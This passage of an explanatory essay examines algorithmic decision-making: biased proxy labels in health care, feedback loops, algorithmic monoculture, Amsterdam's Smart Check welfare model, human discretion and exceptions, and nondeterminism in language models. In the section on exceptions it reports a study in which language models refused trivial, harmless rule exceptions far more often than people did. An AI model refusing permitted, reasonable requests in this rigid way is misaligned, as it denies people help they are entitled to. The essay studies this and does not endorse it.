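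The company now buys a system that allocates inspections in proportion to recorded hazards. Site A has 8 of the 10 recorded hazards, so it gets 80 inspections again. On average, inspectors again find 8 hazards there and 2 at B, so the system repeats the allocation the following year. The mistake is never corrected by the records, which even seem to confirm the system's advice, because inspectors found four times as many hazards at A, as the system had predicted.

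If sites A and B get n_A and n_B inspections and have hazard rates p_A and p_B, the next year's allocation is in the ratio

(n_A × p_A) : (n_B × p_B)

When the two rates are equal, they cancel out, so any starting ratio persists, including one that came from habit. When the rates really do differ, the allocation shifts too far. If B were twice as hazardous as A, its share would go from 20% to 33%, then 50%, then 67%, and eventually to almost everything, even though A would still have hazards.

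Part of the remedy is to divide the hazards found by the number of inspections, which gives 8/80 at A and 2/20 at B, or 10% at both. This works only if the inspections are comparable. If the staff at A send inspectors to the machines that look worst, A will seem more dangerous than it is. Luck also affects the results, since at a hazard rate of 10%, 20 inspections have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding nothing. If the system then sends no inspectors to B, it will get no further evidence about B. To guard against this, the company can choose some machines at random at both sites every year, and accept that many of those inspections will find nothing.

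Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite field evidence for one half of the loop, the effect of enforcement on the records. In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. Another study estimated actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods with similar amounts of speeding. These studies don't measure how far an algorithm trained on the records would continue the pattern.

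### Health costs as a proxy for illness

The best-documented case of a bad proxy label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) linked one widely used tool's scores to health records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

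At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse results on other measures than White patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at that point. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

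The software did not use race. It predicted the next year's medical costs, and its predictions were almost unbiased. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, so a score that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other likely causes of the cost gap, such as transport, demands from work and children, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes.

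The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
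| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these labels. The models differ modestly in the costs and conditions they captured, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

Doctors helped decide who enrolled and could see information that the software left out, but this corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within the same score bands would have made the figure 18.3%, and selecting the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement, but it gives little support to the expectation that the person in charge will notice a biased score and compensate for it.

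The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Keeping the same inputs but using a label that combined health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Later work has reinforced the diagnosis. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data, which the original team had released to protect patients' privacy, and kept future cost as the label. A model with 128 inputs about current health identified more high-need patients than a model with 150 inputs that added past costs and demographics. The smaller model also enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that could identify the less biased label using a sample of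 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A low average error can hide large errors for a small group, such as speakers with a rare accent or an airline with few flights. Suppose a system estimates how long aircraft need at the gate. The home airline has 90 flights a day and a visiting airline has 10. The system gives each home flight one minute too many and each visiting flight nine minutes too few. The errors add up to zero (90 × 1 − 10 × 9), so the system has no bias on average, and the average error ignoring direction is only 1.8 minutes. Neither average shows that the visiting airline is short of time on every flight.

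Further training might not help. Suppose a new version halves the home airline's error to 30 seconds but raises the visitor's to 12 minutes. The average error falls from 1.8 to 1.65 minutes, so the developers report an improvement.

Plain accuracy has a similar flaw when the event is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. A fault detector that never raised an alarm could be just as accurate. The airport or workshop therefore needs separate error figures for each party and each kind of error, including its direction. For a party with only a few flights, those figures will be uncertain for a long time.

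### One system in many places

An organisation that catches such an error can correct its own system, but many other organisations may have bought the same one. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 about "algorithmic leviathans", and others use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when everyone relies on a single algorithm for the same kind of decision. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reconstruct the worry in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. A job applicant rejected by one employer can normally try the next, but if all employers use the same software, the next one will presumably reject them too. A small airline would be in a similar position if one supplier's tool overestimated its delays at every airport it served.

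Hedden and Raghavan think the argument fails for hiring, because the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms there are. Suppose there are three candidates and two firms, each filling one job. If both firms use the same randomly chosen ranking, a given candidate comes last and misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way. A shared algorithm is riskier for a group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, but other assumptions favour the shared algorithm.

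This reply works for near gates, since some airline will get each of them. It works less well for warnings and suspicions, because their number isn't fixed. Suppose ten ports use hazard detectors, each with a 5% chance of being blind to a certain kind of corrosion. If ten suppliers built the detectors independently, at least one port will almost certainly notice the corrosion and can warn the others. If all ten ports use the same detector, there is a 5% chance that none of them will notice, even though the expected number of blind ports is the same in both cases.

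A system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, came close to this. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the pattern hard to notice.

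Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm can waste information. Different algorithms make partly different errors, so when one employer overlooks a good candidate, another may find them. A single system that combines all the algorithms could do at least as well, though it may not be practical to build. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier finding that adopting one algorithm can leave everyone worse off overall, even if it is better than any alternative available to individual firms.

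Recent results suggest that the harm depends heavily on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in one mathematical model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare in that model is not grave, but a limit on the total loss gives little information about who bears it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* examines a freight market in which language models act for the shippers. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, and whether they stayed similar depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded, rather than on which models took part. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment in which language models kept making similar choices when the rewards favoured being different, while people in the same games learned to differ.

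Buying from several suppliers may not avoid the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Bommasani and colleagues, who found that separate systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same people.

### Is an algorithm's bias easier to correct?

Defenders of algorithms reply, with good reason, that bias is easier to find and correct in a model than in a person. An auditor can run 50,000 old cases through a model, change one detail in each and run them again. Nobody can do that with a caseworker, who would get tired, remember the files and probably behave differently under observation. A correction to shared software also reaches every user at once, while an organisation has to retrain its staff one by one and start again when they leave. Hedden and Raghavan add, in favour of a single algorithm, that a pattern of discrimination is easier to trace to one ranking than to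 the combined effect of many. In the health-cost case, researchers found the cause of the bias, and using a different label removed most of it.

But that case was unusually favourable for detecting bias. The researchers had the model's scores and the quantity it predicted, which companies seldom disclose. They also had blood tests and other evidence of illness that did not depend on cost. Someone had also chosen to check for bias, which does not always happen. Lighthouse Reports, a journalists' organisation that has investigated welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries, asked the city of Rotterdam and the French social security agency CNAF whether they had checked their models. Rotterdam said it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

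Amsterdam did look, so its experience is a better test of the reply. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to recommend which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people at home, and according to a city official, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's approach. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using a type of model whose workings staff could follow. It also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and the council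 opposed the project.

The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
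| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By three of these measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that the city's data labelled about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. When these rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't treat the groups equally on every measure. If it correctly flagged 70% of the applications that needed investigation and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, in both groups, about 33% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 22% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The city therefore chose one measure to equalise, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

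To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the correction considerably widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents did worse than before compared with other applicants. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, also warned that balancing migrants against non-migrants wouldn't guarantee fairness to groups such as migrant women.

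The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of that in the first version of Smart Check, and they more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. In internal tests the corrected model was fairer than the caseworkers on most measures and 20% more accurate at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

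In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were justified. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

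Selective labels probably explain the extra flags. The training data came only from people the city had already investigated, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Raising the threshold for flagging would have been an easy remedy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% or more would appear by chance about one time in six. With more wrong flags, chance would be a less likely explanation.

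The measurements of the model's bias may also have been biased. The city counted a flag as wrong when its staff decided that the application had not needed investigation, and it admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If the staff were stricter with one group, the model's apparent bias would change even if the model stayed the same. The health researchers could check the cost label against blood tests, but Amsterdam had no comparable check on its staff's labels.

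The pilot also cannot show whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. Lighthouse Reports says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison of bias, but the Pulitzer Center account says that a person reviewed the same applications alongside it. Whichever account is right, staff had to check each flag before a full investigation began, and other staff made the final decision on benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's official description of the system in the Algorithm Register.

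Amsterdam's experience supports only part of the defenders' reply. The city could measure the model's bias and adjust it, but the adjustment did not work on new applicants. After the pilot, the city returned to screening by caseworkers, which it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why the city held the algorithm to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. It could have kept measuring the caseworkers' errors without Smart Check.

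## The case that AI is too objective

A system trained on accurate records can still recommend something an experienced person would refuse to do. People often explain this by calling the system too objective. That phrase covers at least four different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Four faults with one name

The system may lack a fact because nobody recorded it. A maintenance system might recommend leaving a pump in service because its temperature and vibration are normal, when the engineer who walked past it that morning smelled burning. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn more broadly that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to count, and that leaving out everything else changes the decision itself. A caseworker who used to ask whether a family was coping might end up asking how many appointments it had missed. One reply is that the organisation should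 collect the missing fact, for example by giving engineers somewhere to report smells. People also may not use their extra facts well, since interviews didn't help Sarbin's counsellors to predict grades.

Even with all the facts, a system works only towards the objective its developers gave it. Suppose a water company has one repair crew and two burst mains, each of which takes three hours to fix. Street A has 100 households. Street B has 60, and in five of them someone does dialysis at home. The system minimises the total household-hours without water. Starting with A gives 100 × 3 + 60 × 6 = 660 household-hours and starting with B gives 60 × 3 + 100 × 6 = 780, so the system recommends A. The facts and the arithmetic are right, but most people would want the crew to start with B.

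The company can fix this by changing the objective. If each dialysis household counts as *w* ordinary ones, street B counts as 55 + 5*w* households, and the crew should go there first whenever *w* is more than 9. A simpler option is a constraint, such as a rule that no dialysis household may go without water for more than four hours. But then the crew would start with B even if street A had 10,000 households, which the company might not want either. Somebody has to choose. The original objective wasn't neutral either, because somebody chose to count every household equally, which is a judgement that a dialysis patient's water matters no more than anyone else's.

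Impartiality can be a fault when someone has a special duty. Suppose a shipyard planner promises a ferry operator that its vessel will be back in the water by Friday, and the operator sells tickets for the weekend. The scheduling system then puts another customer's ship first because the job is shorter. It treats the two customers equally, although the planner made a promise to only one of them. The best reply is that the yard should enter promises as deadlines, which the system can schedule around. A reason the planner would be embarrassed to write down, such as an old friendship with the ferry's owner, probably shouldn't decide whose ship comes first. This reply is even stronger for public bodies, whose staff owe everyone the same service. A caseworker who has known a claimant for years may understand the claim better, but that knowledge doesn't create a duty of loyalty.

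A system can also defeat a rule's purpose by applying the rule correctly. Suppose a benefits office closes any claim whose holder doesn't return a form within 28 days, to clear out abandoned claims. One claimant spends the month in intensive care and returns the form on day 30. The system has the hospital dates on file, but the rule has no exception for illness, so the system recommends closing the claim. The office could add that exception to the rule. Every seriously ill claimant would then benefit, including those who would otherwise have faced an unsympathetic official.

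All these replies require the organisation to write down the missing consideration. That works if someone has thought of it and it comes up often enough to be worth recording. The complaint is hardest to answer when nobody could have listed the consideration in advance.

### Soft factors and negotiability

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops in which 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States described what they think a person adds to a decision. Each workshop lasted three hours and began with a long introduction to AI. Participants then discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. For each task, they compared three systems that differed mainly in how they balanced accuracy against explanation, appeal or oversight.

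They thought AI suited tasks with clear criteria, such as fining drivers who run a red light or judging whether an athlete crossed a line. Some also trusted it with complicated technical work such as flying an aircraft. They thought it unsuited to moral judgements and to what the researchers call *soft factors*, qualities that are intangible or hard to specify. Examples included whether an applicant would fit into a team, how much a patient with a bad hip was suffering, and how strongly someone with cancer wanted to live. Some of these are just unrecorded facts. Doctors already ask patients to rate their pain, for example, and a model could use the answer.

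*Negotiability* is the researchers' term for being able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the established criteria and consider something else, such as a family catastrophe or a personal relationship. The person asking doesn't claim that the data are wrong or that the rules were misapplied. One British participant, who worked in social housing, was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent. But when a tenant explains why they can't pay, the participant said, "a human will always have to do that".

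Other examples reflect less well on human judgement. An American participant missed the kind of bank manager who would lend money because he knew your family, though such a manager would be little help to a family new to town. Another had phoned a credit card company at eleven and at one o'clock and got two different answers. Some participants liked this variation, which is called noise when it occurs among underwriters and judges, because it gave them more chances of a favourable decision.

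When staff would decide the same case differently, customers who keep asking do better. If 30% of a company's staff would waive a late fee, a customer who calls once has a 30% chance of avoiding it. One who calls three times and reaches a different person each time has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The fee then falls mainly on people who call once or not at all.

The workshops took place in late 2019, before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss their circumstances, and the participants were imagining systems that most of them had never used. Woodruff and colleagues accept that today's systems may be more flexible than people assume. They also describe participants' views of AI's objectivity as mixed, so "too objective" isn't quite the right name for the complaint, which was more about rigidity.

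### Professionals, models and exceptions

Professionals who make decisions about other people raise similar objections. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes an American child-welfare assessment that did not account for the uncertainty in each case and left caseworkers no room for discretion. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of observation at an agency, found caseworkers doing extra "repair work" because of faults in their tools. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, defends discretion where goals change and students need to trust their adviser. It accepts that discretion can do harm where a good decision depends mostly on accurate prediction, the kind of decision Meehl's evidence covers.

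Experiments with judges show how hard it is to tell wisdom from bias. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task that 31 American federal judges had already done. It was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and the materials varied in two ways, namely how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy. GPT-4o's depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, like those of law students in the same experiment, and changes to the prompt did not make it more like the judges. "The AI was a formalist," Posner said in a 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

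Posner and Saran regard the judges' flexibility as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Norton (2025), an American bankruptcy judge, highlights this passage, along with an argument that made her laugh: GPT-4o must be the worse judge, since it decided as students do and professional judges are presumably better than students. But experience could have made the judges wiser or just more comfortable acting on their sympathies, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A defendant's likeability is a poor reason to decide a war crimes appeal differently. In another experiment that Posner described, about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made errors of fact or law, while the models made no errors.

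Everyday cases provide better evidence for exceptions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 people with 13 language models in six scenarios. Each scenario had a rule and ten versions that broke it to different degrees.

| Situation | People who made an exception |
|---|---|
| Flour for a friend costs one cent more than the friend's limit | 92.3% |
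| A driver at a red light sees that someone ahead has fainted | 83.3% |
| A family earns one dollar too much for welfare benefits | 79.1% |
| A customer returns a shirt that was already torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
| An address is 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| An address is 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

People distinguished between trivial and serious breaches, but the models usually refused both. In all 60 versions, people refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, but people still refused less often than they did in 48 of the 60. Even when the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason about consequences, it refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset.

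OpenAI models became less rigid after the researchers trained them on just 50 examples of people's decisions and explanations. The models' decisions became much more like people's, even in unrelated scenarios. The researchers tested only models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agreement with people is also a doubtful measure of good judgement. Four in five participants would have paid the family that was a dollar over the limit, but an official who did so might be breaking the law. A family two dollars over would then have nearly as good a claim. The participants had no budget to protect and did not have to justify the exception to anyone.

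### Equity and the limits of rules

Aristotle gives the classic argument for exceptions in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be written in general terms, he argues, but no general statement about human affairs is right in every case. A legislator therefore chooses a rule that is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When a case comes up that the legislator did not anticipate, the right decision is the one the legislator would have made with that case in mind. Aristotle calls this correction *equity* and compares it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

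Equity in this sense allows fewer exceptions than it might seem to, because an official must follow the legislator's purpose rather than personal preference. The patient in intensive care clearly qualifies for an exception, because the office wanted to close abandoned claims and this claim isn't abandoned. The family one dollar over the income limit probably doesn't qualify, since whoever set the limit knew that some families would fall just above it.

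The political scientist Michael Lipsky made exceptions part of the theory of public administration. In 1969 he introduced the term *street-level bureaucracy* for the police officers, teachers and other staff who turn policies into decisions about individuals. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) explains Lipsky's idea of discretion as choosing not to enforce a policy exactly as stated, in order to achieve the organisation's goal. For example, a teacher might let a capable student take a course without the prerequisite. Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, adds that such staff often receive vague and conflicting instructions. A caseworker told to be both quick and thorough needs discretion just to do the job.

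Alkhatib and Bernstein use this account to explain why algorithms make strange decisions in unfamiliar cases. An official who meets a new kind of case can reconsider what the rule means before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, and can change that boundary only after the decision, if someone provides a correction. In 2008 mothers protested because Facebook had removed photographs of breastfeeding. The company made an exception to its ban on nudity, and its moderators had to decide whether the exception applied if the baby was not feeding at that moment, or if the child was much older. The moderators could discuss the purpose of the exception before deciding, but an image classifier sorts a new photograph according to those it was trained on.

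This account fits classifiers better than language models, which can write out a long discussion of an unusual case before answering. But that discussion helps only if it can change how the model interprets the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested models designed to reason before answering, and these also refused exceptions far more often than people did.

A more basic objection to algorithms applies even to familiar cases. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019), *individual justice* requires assessing each person's own qualities and circumstances, without generalising from similar people. A model can't do this however many inputs it has, because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same inputs. In effect, it always judges people as members of a group, though the group may be very small. *Human Judgment in algorithmic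 loops* (Binns, 2022) concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

Taken literally, the ideal of judging every case as unique is too demanding for people as well. An official who accepts a late form because the claimant was in intensive care is relying on the general reason that serious illness excuses lateness, and should accept the next such patient's late form too. But the official can meet a more modest standard by considering a reason that nobody had thought of before, which a model with a fixed set of inputs can't do.

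Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, go further and argue that no set of rules could capture good judgement. In their main example, a military targeting system correctly identifies an enemy combatant but misses a moral reason not to attack. They add that developers would probably have coded people's sensitivity to such reasons already if it were possible. This argument is weak because developers leave out many things that would be easy to include, such as the dialysis patients. Even if the rules can never be complete, people may see too many moral exceptions, just as Meehl's clinicians saw too many broken legs, and it is harder to track how often people are right about the moral ones.

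### The rule against fettering discretion

When a statute gives a public body discretion, English administrative law and the legal systems derived from it require the body to listen. It must not *fetter* its discretion by committing itself in advance to a policy without exceptions, and a court can quash a decision made under such a policy. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a Hong Kong legal guide, explains that a decision-maker who applies a blanket policy has a closed mind, because the outcome is the same whatever the facts of the case.

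The rule allows more consistency than this might suggest. The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, which reached the House of Lords in 1970. The government had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment but refused them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, lost its case. Lord Reid said that an official with this discretion must not "shut his ears to an application", but that a department handling many similar applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

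A welfare office could therefore rely heavily on a system's recommendations. But if the statute leaves the office a choice, an order to follow the system in every case could be unlawful, however accurate the system is. Meehl's principle that the actuary has the final word would need an exception there. The rule against such orders concerns public powers, so a shipping company can normally tell its staff to follow a system. Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines* reports that the Australian ombudsman's 2025 guidelines tell agencies to find out whether a process involves judgement or discretion and to take legal advice on whether they may automate it.

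### What discretion lets in

Someone who can make exceptions can also use them to favour people. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so a teacher who waives a prerequisite for anyone who asks can end up favouring men without meaning to. Discretion also invites flattery and threats, which are pointless against an official who has no choice. A fixed rule lets junior staff refuse a powerful customer without taking the blame. *Regulatory discretion* (2021) describes the general danger as a risk to the uniform application of fairness and equality norms.

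Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that consistent automation could benefit the rule of law because it can remove capriciousness and leave a record that makes decisions easier to review. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) adds that human decision-making is itself a kind of algorithm, which governments have always used, and that it is arguably more complex than digital algorithms and easier to abuse.

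Discretionary decisions may also be less tailored to the individual than they look. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that decision trees with only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A defendant who expects individual attention may often be judged by a short, unwritten rule. However, this doesn't show that judges never recognise a real exception, because a model can fit most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few in which discretion mattered.

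Many of the considerations that people cite in favour of discretion could be built into the system instead. Binns imagines two applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A college that regards this as a sign of greater ability can raise the scores of all such applicants. Choosing which features to count already involves moral assumptions, so the adjusted system is no less objective than the original. The adjustment is still a generalisation, and would be too generous to someone who grew up speaking both languages.

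*Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) describes an Italian project in which an algorithm proposes new terms for leases that Covid-19 disrupted. The judge may change these terms but must justify doing so. Written reasons let other people check whether similar tenants got similar exceptions.

### When one system has both faults

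The same system can be both biased by its data and too objective. Letting staff depart from its advice may help with either problem or make matters worse. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) points out that human discretion can correct an algorithm's bias, but that people can also follow its recommendations selectively, in ways that disadvantage people who already face discrimination.

Suppose a housing association uses software to recommend which tenants in arrears should get a formal warning. The software learned from old records in which staff marked tenants as uncooperative if they missed phone calls. Because staff called during the day, people who work nights missed more calls, and the software now overestimates the risk that they won't pay. It also can't take into account a good explanation, such as an employer's mistake with last month's wages.

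There are 100 day workers and 100 night workers, and the two groups are equally reliable. The software recommends unjustified warnings for 10 of the day workers and 20 of the night workers. All 30 have a good explanation, and staff will cancel the warning if they hear it. But the office is open only during the day, so 80% of the day workers get through to someone, compared with 40% of the night workers. The table shows how many unjustified warnings remain, and how many would remain if the association corrected the records so that the software made 10 mistakes in each group.

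| Records | Can staff cancel warnings? | Day workers | Night workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | No | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Biased | Yes | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Corrected | No | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Corrected | Yes | 2 | 6 | 8 |

With the biased records, letting staff cancel warnings reduces unjustified warnings for both groups and more than halves the total. But night workers go from getting twice as many as day workers to six times as many. Correcting the records makes the groups equal only if staff can't cancel anything. The total is lowest when the association corrects the records and lets staff cancel warnings, although night workers then get three times as many unjustified warnings as day workers. That remaining gap comes from the office's opening hours, so the association could reduce it by phoning tenants in the evening before sending a warning. Real staff would also cancel some justified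 warnings, which the table doesn't count.

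## Whether AI systems are in fact consistent

The argument for algorithms and the two arguments against them mostly rest on the assumption that the software treats like cases alike. Burgess's parole count did, but many of the systems that organisations now buy do so only in some respects or not at all.

### Three kinds of consistency

Suppose a maintenance system reads an engineer's report on a pump and recommends either repair or continued use. The system is *repeatable* if the same report always gets the same recommendation. It is *robust* if the recommendation stays the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the sentences. It is *stable* if the recommendation stays the same after a retraining or update that added no new evidence about such pumps.

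| Type of system | Repeatable? | Robust? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring formula | Yes | Yes, once someone has entered the scores | Yes, until someone changes the formula |
| Trained classifier | Usually | Mostly, because it takes numbers and categories rather than sentences | Often not |
| Large language model | Not reliably | Not reliably | Often not |

A trained classifier, such as the bail model that Kleinberg and colleagues built, is fitted to past cases and turns a fixed list of inputs into a category or risk score. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which compares ways of recommending actions for students, treats its trained model's repeatability as guaranteed by design, because the same inputs go through the same calculation. But even a formula can give the same pump two different results if two engineers score its vibration differently.

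### Why the same question can get different answers

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the token that decides the recommendation has a 60% chance of being "repair" and a 40% chance of being "keep", ten engineers who submit the same report will get, on average, six recommendations to repair the pump and four to keep using it.

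A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which ought to make the answer repeatable, but rounding can prevent this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

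*LLM-42* (2026) explains that providers process many people's requests together in batches, and that their chips split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same report can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too.

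Engineers can remove most of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that storing numbers at higher precision almost eliminated it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that produces identical output every time but has some drawbacks. But these fixes only make a system repeatable when the input is identical. If a model is split 50.1% to 49.9% between two answers about a pump, it will give the same answer to the same report every time, but an extra comma in the report could still reverse that answer.

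Every word of a request enters the calculation, so wording that the organisation considers irrelevant can change the result. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. Rewriting the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. One model also tended to choose whichever answer came first. The models were older ones. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on clearer cases should vary less.

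Providers also replace their models, sometimes without changing the name that customers use. The main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the latest version of each model available at the time of the request, and the records did not show which version had answered. An organisation with such records couldn't tell whether a new recommendation reflected a change in the pump or in the software. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, suggests that changing the model can affect results more than rerunning it. When three models graded the same answers, the spread between models was two to four times the spread between ten runs of one model.

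### Repeat runs of professional tasks

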